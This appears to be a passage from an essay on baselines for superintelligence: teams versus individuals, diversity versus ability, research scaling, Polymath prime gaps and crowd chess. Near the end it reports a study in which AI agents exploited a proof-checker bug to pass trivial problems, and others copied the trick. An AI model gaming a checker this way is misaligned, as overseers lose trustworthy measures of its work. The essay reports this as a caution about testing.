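If the factor is real, a group that beats other groups at one task tends to beat them at others. That doesn't show that groups outperform their best members. A group could score high on the factor and still lose to its own strongest player at checkers.

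### Does diversity beat ability?

In most of the examples so far, the group's members are fixed, but an organisation can choose its members. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers.

Their simulation arranges 2,000 positions in a circle and gives each a random value. The aim is to find the highest value. A "problem solver" is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. With the list 12, 4, 13, the program checks the position 12 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 4 places and 13 places, and repeats the list until none of the steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such lists. A group of ten chosen at random found higher values than a group of the ten that did best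 individually.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result, and the lists from one of her runs show why it can happen. Three of her ten best lists contain the same step lengths, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. A program with those steps gets stuck at the same positions whatever the order, so where one of the three lists gets stuck, the other two do too. The random lists have more varied steps, so when one gets stuck another can often move on.

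Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that randomness, rather than diversity, explains Hong and Page's result. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity by their measure, those groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. She adds that the simulation is artificial, because a program that checked all 2,000 positions would beat every team.

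Thompson mainly criticizes the theorem that Hong and Page published alongside the simulation. She illustrates it with six different solvers, one of them the best, and unlimited exact copies of each. A group of fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six. The fifty best from a pool of ten thousand will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The theorem assumes that copies do no better than a single original, that each solver sometimes fails, and that some solver can always improve on a wrong answer. The mixed group must therefore do better, but Thompson says this has little to do with hiring two hundred people from a pool of thousands.

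Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that clarifies what is left of the claim. Four possible answers, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 can improve a to b and c to d. Solver 2 can only improve b to c, and Solver 3 only a to b. If each solver starts from each answer equally often, Solver 1's final answers are worth 0.75 on average, and the other solvers' about 0.69.

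| Team | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| Solver 1, with any number of copies | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1.00 |

Two weaker solvers beat any number of copies of the best one. A partner helps when it can make progress where the others get stuck, and being different doesn't guarantee that. Solver 3 differs from Solver 1, though less than Solver 2 does, but it adds nothing to a team with Solver 1 because Solver 1 can already improve a to b. Romaniega regards being able to make progress where others get stuck as a form of ability, and shows that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic, which exclude the copies.

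*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it welcomes her point about randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports an attempt to replicate the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when. Tests with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

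Thompson seems right that the theorem can't justify a hiring policy. But the narrower claim that much of a team of top performers is redundant if they all use identical methods still looks sound. An organisation baseline should therefore assume experts whose skills complement one another, rather than the top thousand people in a single ranking.

### Which tasks raise the group baseline?

A group clearly outperforms its best member when the members' work can be added together, as in collecting data or writing separate parts of a large program. It also does better in searches where many people each have a small chance of finding the answer and anyone can recognise it, and in estimates where people's errors are largely independent and no expert is far ahead of the rest. A machine could outperform every individual at these tasks and still do worse than a group.

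The two baselines are about equal when one person's skill decides the outcome and the others can only follow, as in the shared chess game, or when everyone would make the same mistake. When every member must succeed at the same task, the group does worse than its best member, so a sensible organisation gives the task to that person alone.

Large projects usually mix these types, and a good organisation can change the mix. If a job has twenty steps that must all succeed, an expert who works alone with 95 percent reliability per step finishes it correctly about 36 percent of the time. If two equally good people attempt each step independently, and a correct result is easy to recognise, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole job about 95 percent of the time. A machine with 98 percent reliability per step would finish the job correctly about 67 percent of the time, much more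 often than the expert but much less often than the organisation.

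## How much does capability grow from a team to a whole research field?

A second person attempting each step of a job helps far more than a thousandth would. To describe how joint output grows with the number of people, economists often use a power law. If one person working alone produces 1 unit, then $N$ equally able people working in parallel produce

$$Y = N^{\lambda}$$

The *parallelisation exponent* λ (lambda) sets how fast the returns diminish as people are added. Each person adds less than the one before if λ is below 1, and the same amount if λ is 1.

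| λ | Output of 10 people | Output of 10,000 people | Gain from the team to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 1,000 | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 100 | 32 times |

At a λ of 0.75, 10,000 people produce as much as 1,000 would if they didn't interfere with each other's work. At a λ of 0.5, they produce only as much as 100 would.

The exponent λ also affects how many ordinary people it takes to match an exceptional one. If individual output is exponentially distributed, 15 average workers outproduce the best of a million people when their work adds up. It takes 34 if λ is 0.75, and 197 if λ is 0.5.

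The formula measures how much work is done, which isn't quite the same as capability. A field with a thousand times one person's output may still fail at a problem that needs a single very clever idea.

### Why extra people add less

Some of the loss is duplication. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems worth working on, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. A hundred researchers will cover about 95 of the problems, and 1,000 will cover about 632. Ten thousand will cover practically all of them, but that is only 58 percent more than 1,000 researchers managed. (The repeated work isn't entirely wasted, since some people fail and others can check their results.)

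Economists call this duplication the stepping-on-toes effect. Patent races make it worse, because rival firms run the same research at the same time and only one of them gets the patent. Researchers inside a single company can find out what their colleagues are doing, so duplication should be a smaller problem there than across a whole field.

People also have to tell each other what they have found. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form nearly 50 million. Fields rely on journals, conferences and managers instead of keeping every pair in touch, but these take time and lose detail.

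Then there are steps that must happen in order. A chemist can't analyse a compound before someone has made it. If a share $s$ of a project consists of such steps, and $N$ people divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than one person by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

If 5 percent of the work must happen in order, ten people finish about 6.9 times as fast as one. Ten thousand people finish only about 20 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of people.

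λ is therefore unlikely to be the same at every size. In this example, going from one person to ten brings the gain that a λ of about 0.84 would predict, but going from ten people to 10,000 brings the gain that a λ of about 0.15 would predict. Someone who estimated the exponent from small teams could badly overestimate what a whole field would achieve on a project like this.

### Why λ is hard to measure

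The exponent comes from models of long-run economic growth. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this. In his modified model, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows. The model's central equation is usually written as

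$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which new ones arrive, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old knowledge makes discovery easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, and $\phi$ is below 1, the stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate

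$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \phi}$$

Long-run growth figures can therefore be used to estimate the ratio of λ to $1 - \phi$, but not λ itself. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 2 percent. These figures fit a λ of 1 and a $\phi$ of −1, which would mean that researchers never get in each other's way but every discovery makes the next one harder. They also fit a λ of 0.5 and a $\phi$ of 0, which would mean that discovery gets no harder but researchers get in each other's way a great deal. Ten thousand researchers do as much as 10,000 lone ones in the first case, but only as much as 100 in the second.

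A sudden tenfold increase in researchers would distinguish these worlds, because the flow of ideas would rise tenfold in one and about threefold in the other. But nobody can expand physics tenfold while keeping an unchanged copy for comparison. When a government expands a field quickly, as in wartime, it also changes the field's budget and goals. Values such as 0.75 and 0.5 are reasonable guesses rather than measurements, so a conclusion that holds for only one of them is weak.

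### More researchers, slower progress per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on large research efforts. It defines growth as the number of researchers multiplied by *research productivity*, the growth per researcher. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

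Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in chips falls by 7 percent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years, as quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020). The blog also shows their results for farming, where the number of researchers has risen while the growth of crop yields has slowed. For the United States economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage from the research quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. Bloom and colleagues explain that growth has continued because large increases in research effort made up for the falling productivity.

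Comparing eighteen chip researchers today with one in the 1970s doesn't show that eighteen people now achieve only as much as one, because the researcher in the 1970s was working on easier problems. Finding out how much eighteen people add today would require comparing them with one person working on today's chips.

The figures also don't show how much of the eighteenfold fall comes from crowding and how much from harder problems. If λ is 1, all of it comes from harder problems. If λ is 0.75, crowding accounts for a factor of about 2 and harder problems for about 9. If λ is 0.5, each accounts for a factor of about 4.

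Measuring progress by growth rates also makes a field look less capable than counting its achievements would, though growth rates seem the better measure for an economy. Doubling the density of a modern chip adds far more transistors than doubling it did fifty years ago, so productivity would appear to rise steeply if it were measured by transistors added per researcher.

Continued progress in chips is probably the most important finding for comparing one person with many. The field kept up with Moore's law by growing, while a lone engineer as good as the best of the 1970s would have fallen further and further behind.

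### The rise of teams

Researchers increasingly choose to work in teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) studied scientific papers and patents over five decades. Teams wrote 17.5 percent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000. The trend was as strong in social science as in science and engineering, so expensive laboratory equipment can't be the whole explanation.

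Wuchty and colleagues studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents and found a shift towards teams in nearly every field. Teams typically received more citations for their work than individuals did, and this lead grew over time. Teams also came to produce the exceptionally influential work, even in fields where solo authors had once produced it.

This doesn't show that four people achieve more together than they would separately. Suppose a paper by four authors gets twice as many citations as a paper by one. Four solo papers would then get twice as many citations in total as the joint paper. The team produces as much as two people working alone, as a λ of 0.5 predicts.

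The finding about exceptional work is more relevant to superintelligence, because many ordinary papers don't add up to a great one. If the most influential research now comes from teams, then teams probably now surpass the best individual in most sciences. But citations are a crude measure, because a larger team has more friends and colleagues to cite its paper. The most promising projects may also attract teams in the first place. And a team that writes one paper is much smaller than a field of 10,000 researchers.

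### Gaps between prime numbers

In 2013 and 2014, an individual and a large group took turns working on the same problem in mathematics. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so it isn't obvious that any fixed gap keeps recurring. In the spring of 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that one does, by showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70,000,000.

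Other mathematicians then tried to lower this number through Polymath, a series of projects in which people work on one problem together online. According to the retrospective *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), the group planned to understand Zhang's argument as thoroughly as possible and then get the lowest number they could from it. They reached 4,680. As they were finishing their paper, James Maynard found a different method that avoided many of the technicalities and gave 600. The group took up his method and reached 246.

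| Who | Bound on the gap | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 70,000,000 | The first proof that any bound exists |
| Polymath | 4,680 | A close study and improvement of Zhang's proof |
| Maynard | 600 | A much simpler method |
| Polymath | 246 | A more general version of Maynard's method, with heavy computation |

The group lowered the bound by a factor of almost 15,000 in its first round, compared with Maynard's factor of about 8. But these factors are a poor measure of who contributed most, because Zhang was the first to prove that any bound existed, and Maynard's method also gave the first proof that primes cluster in threes, fours and larger groups within intervals of bounded length.

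The individuals supplied the two new ideas, while the group contributed careful checking, many small improvements and calculations that would have taken one person much longer. The group also made some theoretical advances. Polymath (2014), in *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, generalised Maynard's sieve, a technique for picking out primes. The same work lowers the bound to 6 if a strong but unproved conjecture about how evenly primes are spread is true.

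Much of the first round was unnecessary for the final result. *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) points out that the method behind the bounds of 600 and 246 needs none of Zhang's results. More people working on Zhang's argument could have lowered the bound somewhat below 4,680, but they might never have reached 246. How much adding people helps depends on whether they are working on the right approach, which λ does not account for.

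Zhang and Maynard both relied on earlier work, so their results don't prove that individuals outperform a field. Maynard modified a sieve developed by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. Zhang needed a smoothed version of it, which, according to *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, had been public for more than six years before he saw how to use it. Anyone in the field could have read about it in that time, so a field's combined knowledge is a poor guide to what the field can do by a given date.

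Size still helped, because a larger field has more people who might have the idea. *Primes in intervals of bounded length* (Granville, 2014) records that Terence Tao, who led the Polymath project, developed Maynard's approach independently at about the same time. The two duplicated each other's work, so the field got one discovery from two of its best mathematicians. But the duplication also suggests that the discovery didn't depend on any one person, and that the field would have lost very little time if Maynard had worked on something else.

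### One champion against thousands

Mathematicians can follow many different approaches at once, but a team playing chess must settle on one move at a time. In several online games, a single strong player has faced "the World", a team that anyone could join and that played whichever move got the most votes. In the games against Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, voters had up to a day for each move. The World also had strong players as coaches.

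| Opponent | Year | Players for the World | Length in moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | over 58,000 | 62 | Kasparov won |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | 24 | Anand won |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | over 143,000 | 32 | Draw |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,054 | 41 | Rozman won |

The largest crowd lost to the weakest opponent, Rozman, who is an international master, a title below grandmaster. The other three opponents have all been world champion. Four games are a very small sample, and the opponents and coaches varied, but these games give no sign that a larger crowd plays better.

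The game against Kasparov is the best evidence in favour of crowds. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, reported that it took four months, and Kasparov later called it the greatest game in the history of chess. *kasparov versus the world*, an essay by Michael Nielsen, explains how the World played so well. Irina Krush, one of its four teenage coaches, collected the best ideas from the public forum and from grandmasters and arranged them in a tree of possible moves and replies. Everyone could see the tree, so people didn't waste time on lines already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

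The most original idea came from one person and others helped to test it, as with the prime gaps. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how Krush found the World's tenth move while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. She checked it with her trainers, presented it on the forum and told another coach about it before the vote, which it won narrowly.

Nielsen concludes that a large group can solve creative problems far beyond any of its members. A chess player who commented on his essay instead credited Krush and a few strong helpers, whose advice the voters followed. He also argued that a champion's advantage shrinks when everyone has a day per move, because weaker players can consult books and try moves on a board. He would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters together to beat Kasparov under these conditions. His account seems closer to the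 truth, although Krush did take useful ideas from unexpected people. The World looks more like a small expert team helped by thousands of people looking for ideas than like 58,000 players combined.

Foolish votes did surprisingly little harm, even though 2.4 percent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so if half the voters chose at random, each move would get less than 2 percent of the total vote from them. The other half could still easily get a sensible move chosen.

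A mistake that looks attractive is much more dangerous. The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) describes how the World, playing against Anand, took a pawn with its queen. The capture also defended one pawn and attacked another, but it allowed a crushing attack on the World's king. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that 35 percent of the voters playing Carlsen chose a fifth move that would have lost a piece. The other voters split their votes, so the blunder lost by only 700 votes.

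Voting one move at a time also makes it hard to keep to a plan, since a different majority can win each vote. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* (TarjeiJS), a coach of the team playing Rozman complains that the voters kept exchanging pieces regardless of what the team discussion advised. The voters narrowly avoided a bad pawn move on move 16, then played it on move 17. On the next move, the coaches rallied enough support for a good reply, which won by 17 votes.

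Even the well-organised World team of 1999 failed to recognise a correct answer at the critical moment. On move 54 it pushed a pawn and lost, although modern computer analysis shows that a queen move would have drawn. Étienne Bacrot, one of the team's coaches, had recommended the queen move, but the voters followed Krush's advice instead.

Computer help makes all these results harder to interpret. In 1999 both sides used chess programs, and Kasparov also had human advisers and read the World's public discussion. He thought relying on programs had probably misled the World at one point. Programs are far stronger now. Nathaniel Green (2024) argues in *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* that they would mainly help the crowd avoid simple blunders, and that thousands of people would still have to agree when several moves look equally good.

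Most voters in the recent games probably weren't copying a strong program, or the World wouldn't have nearly lost a piece on move five against Carlsen. But a few people could have used one and posted its suggestions on the forum, so the draw doesn't reliably show what humans can do together. For the 1999 game, even the number of people voting is uncertain. Bean explains in *Chess Dispute* that voters eventually needed only a valid email address, and Microsoft had to cancel one round of votes because of ballot stuffing.

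If a task needs one coherent plan, λ may therefore be close to zero once a group has a few strong members, unless somebody coordinates the rest. Research fields avoid much of this problem because their members don't have to agree on what to try next. Maynard could work on his own method while Polymath improved Zhang's. Once he had a proof, other mathematicians could check it and switch to his approach.

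## What would it take to outperform a large organisation of experts?

Real research fields make awkward baselines because their size, tools and methods keep changing. Genewein and colleagues use an imaginary organisation instead. To count as ASI by their definition, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must do this on virtually every kind of task people take on.

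### DeepMind's imaginary organisation

The organisation of experts is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. If it has 30,000 members, they can put 300,000 working years into one problem over ten years.

The imaginary group is well coordinated and has only one thing to do, unlike any real company. A firm with 30,000 employees has to pay wages, answer customers and look after several products, and some of its staff will unknowingly repeat each other's work. A machine could therefore outperform every company on Earth and still fall short of this baseline.

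Genewein and colleagues define the performance of a "collective" as the best result that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether as a group of the ideal size or as a single individual. For a chess match or a contest of quick repartee, the 30,000 would send their best member. The organisation baseline therefore never falls below the best-individual baseline, as it could if all 30,000 had to take part.

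The humans also get a different organisation for each task, with mathematicians on one and surgeons on another. Over 100 tasks, they would put in 30 million working years. The machine must be the same system throughout, although it may consist of millions of instances. No actual organisation could perform that well across the whole list, just as no actual person is the best at everything.

"Outperforms" could mean a better result in the same ten years or an equally good result sooner. A machine that did the group's decade of work in one year would be ten times as fast, and it seems reasonable to count that as outperforming. But Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on any ASI, because an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately has to run for its full length. If the task is to find out what a drug does to people over ten years, the machine can probably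 do no better than tie, so the word "virtually" has to allow for cases like this.

Ten years is also short compared with the history of science. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that models trained on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts, such as force or causality, which people took millennia to develop. A machine with this weakness might still beat a ten-year project if the project needed only concepts people already had.

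### Why the tools date from 2010

The fixed date is meant to stop the imaginary group from building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues say the group couldn't build one in the time allowed. They are probably right, since the real world had far more people and money than the group and didn't produce anything close to an ASI between 2010 and 2020.

But the group can still invent things during its ten years, including AI systems with a single skill. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, dates from 2016. If the task is to win at Go, a group starting in 2010 might spend most of the decade writing a similar program, which the machine would then have to beat. The group might not manage to write one, since AlphaGo's engineers used chips that other people had spent years improving. The fixed date probably prevents people from building a general superintelligence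 first, but not a narrow one.

Testing a machine on a problem that has already been solved can give it an unfair advantage. Suppose the task is to prove Zhang's 2013 result on gaps between primes. The group of experts has to discover a proof, but a model trained on recent text can repeat his. A fair comparison needs either problems that are still unsolved or a machine trained on nothing written after 2010.

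A machine's performance could depend heavily on what it has read. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but text that contains only pre-Newtonian science. They think this model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. If so, some of a machine's apparent lead over the 2010 group would come from the work of later human organisations.

Real organisations keep improving, while the hypothetical one used as the standard stays fixed at its 2010 level. A laboratory that uses today's AI systems may be much more productive than it was in 2010. A machine could meet the 2010 standard and still do worse than that laboratory, so meeting it matters less to an employer each year.

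### A lower bar in the summary

Genewein and colleagues describe their ASI less strictly in other parts of the same work.

| Where the wording appears | People | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | tens of thousands, well coordinated | ten years | those of 2010 |
| Summary | thousands | years | no date given |
| Glossary | a large, well-coordinated group | no period given | no date given |

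The difference can be large. One reading of the summary is 3,000 experts working for three years, and one reading of the main text is 30,000 working for ten. The smaller project has 9,000 working years and the larger has 300,000, about 33 times as many. When the parallelisation exponent λ is used to adjust for crowding, the larger project would still produce about 19 times as much if λ is 0.75, or about 11 times if it is 0.5.

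Many people will only see the looser definition, which appears in the summary. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes that one. Genewein and colleagues would probably not mind much, since they treat intelligence as a continuum and say that they want rough characterisations rather than sharp thresholds. That is reasonable for discussing how AI might develop, but anyone who wants to forecast the date of ASI has to pick one of the two definitions.

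### When people no longer help

A stricter standard would require that adding people to the machine no longer improves its results. On a given task, let $M$ be the machine's performance alone, $H$ the organisation's performance alone, and $C$ the best that the two can do together. They can always ignore whichever side is worse, so

$$C \geq \max(M, H)$$

The organisation baseline requires $M > H$, while the stricter standard requires $C = M$. Any machine that meets the stricter standard is at least as good as the organisation, because if the organisation were better, the machine could improve its results by leaving all the work to the organisation.

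A machine can outperform an organisation of experts and still benefit from working with it. Suppose the machine solves 90 percent of a set of problems and the organisation solves 60 percent. If their failures are independent and anyone can recognise a correct answer, together they solve 96 percent.

Chess went through a period when a computer could be stronger than almost any unaided player and still gain a great deal from human help. The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) describes an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop. The player supplied the strategy and used the laptop to check tactics.

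The stricter standard is attractive because it doesn't have to specify which year's tools the humans may use. They can use the best tool there is, the machine itself, and the test is whether they add anything to what it can do alone.

But $C$ depends on how well people and machines work together, as well as on how good the machine is. If somebody designed a better way for doctors to correct a diagnostic system, the system could stop meeting the standard without getting any worse. People may also know things that a machine can't work out however intelligent it is, such as what they want for dinner. And to show that people add nothing, an examiner would have to rule out every way of combining them with the machine. Genewein and colleagues' definition instead compares the machine with a separate group of people, which seems more practical, even though it allows a machine to count as an ASI while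 people can still improve its work.

### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book also sets a standard above existing organisations, but only for one type of superintelligence. As AISafety.info explains, he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Roughly, a speed superintelligence thinks much faster than a person, a collective one gets its ability from many smaller minds working together, and a quality one thinks better rather than faster.

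Bostrom compares a collective superintelligence with *current* systems, so his baseline is whatever organisations exist at the time, with their faults and their latest tools. DeepMind's group is better coordinated than any of them, but its tools stay the same. If companies became twice as capable through better use of computers, only Bostrom's standard would rise.

Both standards allow a superintelligence to be made of parts that are each no smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level instances, each running many times faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be an ASI. A million instances at ten times human speed would do 10 million working years in one year, more than 30 times what the group of 30,000 does in ten years.

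Whether this is enough depends on how the work divides. If 5 percent of a project's steps must happen in order, the group of 30,000 is already close to the limit of 20 times one person's speed, and a million instances running at human speed would finish hardly any sooner. If they ran at ten times human speed, every step, and so the whole project, would take a tenth of the time. Speed may therefore matter more than the number of instances, at least where the steps are thinking rather than experiments.

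AI instances might also be easier to organise than people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But copies of one model may lack the variety that lets a human group achieve more than its members could separately. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical instances can gain from working together. They say that today's groups of AI agents often benefit from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

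A reader commenting on an AISafety.info article argues that a clever enough arrangement of human-level minds could imitate a single greater mind, and so think more deeply and perhaps even faster. This is possible in principle, but the comment doesn't describe such an arrangement, and existing companies are weak evidence for the claim.

### Are corporations superintelligent already?

If a superintelligence can be made of ordinary minds, the world may already have some. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a popular version of this idea, compares corporations with an imaginary AI whose designers gave it a goal close to helping people, but not quite the same, with disastrous results. In a more sober version, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that the risk of robots taking over is very small, but that corporations are already artificial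 intelligent agents, and people need to find ways to make them behave responsibly.

The case for calling organisations intelligent is based on what they can do. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* points out that economists model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are effective at getting what they prefer. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so the case gets stronger as computers improve. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more illnesses than any one person who works there. Similarly, states can fight wars and run tax systems that no individual could manage alone.

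The blogger Scott Alexander grants part of this in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had argued that the superintelligent AI in stories sounds a lot like modern capitalism, since both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. Alexander calls this a good point and agrees that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers. But he puts evolution in the same category, and evolution doesn't think, so being a powerful optimiser isn't enough to make something a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

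*Intelligence explosion in organizations* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher concerned with the risks of AI, objected that organisations aren't versatile enough. The objection is good if it concerns what companies actually do, since hardly any of them write great novels or prove theorems, but it is weaker if it concerns what they could do. A rich enough company could hire the best novelist alive, and DeepMind's rule about collectives would give it credit for her work. Even then, the company would only match the best individual at writing novels, which isn't enough for a definition that requires it to be "much smarter".

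Other replies concern the kinds of task that organisations are good at. AISafety.info calls corporations superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They far exceed any individual at work that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But more staff can't make a corporation think faster. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles gives the example of StarCraft, a computer game of military strategy, in which a team of reasonably good players who jointly control one army will lose to a single very good player. He suspects that business strategy is similar, and that companies that outwit their rivals usually do so because a few people at the top are unusually clever.

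The critics accept that organisations achieve things no person can, and Kuipers accepts that the interests of corporations and people are closely linked, which needn't be true of an AI. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the baseline. A corporation is superhuman if the standard is one person attempting a large job that divides easily. It isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's 1998 definition, as he pointed out. It can't be a collective superintelligence either, since no current system can vastly outstrip all current systems. Even Genewein and colleagues use the word loosely at one point, when they write that human intelligence adds up to "superintelligent social and organizational entities", because their own definition uses those entities as the baseline.

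The remaining disagreement is whether corporations are a good guide to how an ASI would behave, and the critics seem to have the better case. As AI Impacts notes, people have no distinction between software and hardware, so a fence can stop them from spreading. It won't stop a program that can copy itself to another computer. A corporation also can't rewrite its employees' brains. The history of corporations is therefore useful evidence about what coordination can achieve, but much weaker evidence about whether people could keep an ASI under control.

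### Testing without a control group

Nobody can run DeepMind's comparison as written. Paying 30,000 experts $200,000 a year for ten years would cost $60 billion for one task, and by the time they finished, the machine would be ten years out of date. The organisers also couldn't limit the experts to what was known in 2010, because people can't unlearn what they have read since.

A historical comparison could serve as a rough substitute. An examiner could train a model only on text from before 2010, give it the problems that some field was working on then, and compare its results with what the field had achieved by 2020. However, the real field was less well coordinated than DeepMind's imaginary group, so a model that beat the field might still lose to that group. The model would also have much less training text than a modern one, so a loss might only reflect that limitation.

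Testing a machine on unsolved problems removes the need to restrict what it reads, because there is no answer for it to copy. But a conjecture can be famous for decades while only a few dozen people work on it seriously. A machine that proved it would have outperformed those people, which is impressive but doesn't show that it could outperform 30,000 coordinated experts.

Extrapolating from small groups can also set the bar far too high. On the project where 5 percent of the steps must happen in order, 30,000 people are 20 times as productive as one person. The λ of about 0.84 seen in a team of ten would put the figure at nearly 5,800, almost 300 times too high.

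Genewein and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman intelligence. They suggest generating tests automatically, for example by having AI systems compete against each other, or judging a machine by its progress towards an open-ended goal such as advancing science. Competition gives quick results, but it shows which machine is stronger rather than how either compares with an organisation of people. Scientific progress is closer to what the definition describes, but it gives slow and noisy results.

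A very capable machine may also find ways to get a high score without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Judged only by the checker's results, the agents that cheated might have looked better than any team of mathematicians.

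Mathematicians can at least repair the checker. When a machine designs a national health service, people have to judge whether its plan is better than one 30,000 experts would have written, without the experts' plan to compare it with. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, but it is hard to know how far that holds for plans better than any organisation could produce.

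## What can "smarter than all of humanity combined" mean?

Even an organisation of 30,000 experts is a tiny part of the world's population, and some people say superintelligence must exceed everyone combined. In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses the term "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above humanity's combined intellect, and Elon Musk and others forecast AI in similar terms. But "combined" can mean at least three things.

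On the *total-work* reading, AI does more cognitive work than all people combined. On the *best-effort* reading, AI gets better results than humanity could if everyone coordinated perfectly. On the *contest* reading, AI would win a struggle against humanity as it is, with its rivalries and delays.

Three imaginary systems help separate these readings. The *crowd* is eight billion instances, each with average human ability. The *lone mind* is a single instance far more intelligent than any genius. The *team* is a million expert-level instances that cooperate perfectly. All of them think at human speed and never sleep.

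### Counting hours of thought

The simplest measure of cognitive work is time. About 5 billion people are of working age. If each does 40 hours of mental work a week, humanity does 200 billion hours a week. The crowd works all 168 hours of the week, so it does about 1,340 billion, nearly seven times as much. Even if we count every waking hour of every person, including children, the crowd still does 50% more.

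The team works 168 million hours a week, less than a tenth of one percent of humanity's total. Perhaps an expert's hour should count for more than an ordinary one, but even if each instance produced 14 times as much as an average worker, the team would reach only about 1.2 percent of humanity's total. Fourteen times the average is roughly what the best of a million people would produce if productivity followed an exponential distribution.

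The lone mind works about as many hours as four full-time employees. To overtake humanity, it would need each of its hours to be worth 1.2 billion ordinary ones. They might be, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking by a particular factor, so any figure for how many ordinary hours equal one brilliant hour is arbitrary.

Total work also measures effort rather than achievement. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion used four lists of significant advances in science and technology and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them doubted that a scientific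 community as small as the one in the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress.

That doubt seems justified, and lists of famous advances are a crude measure. But an AI could clearly do most of the thinking in the world without making most of the discoveries.

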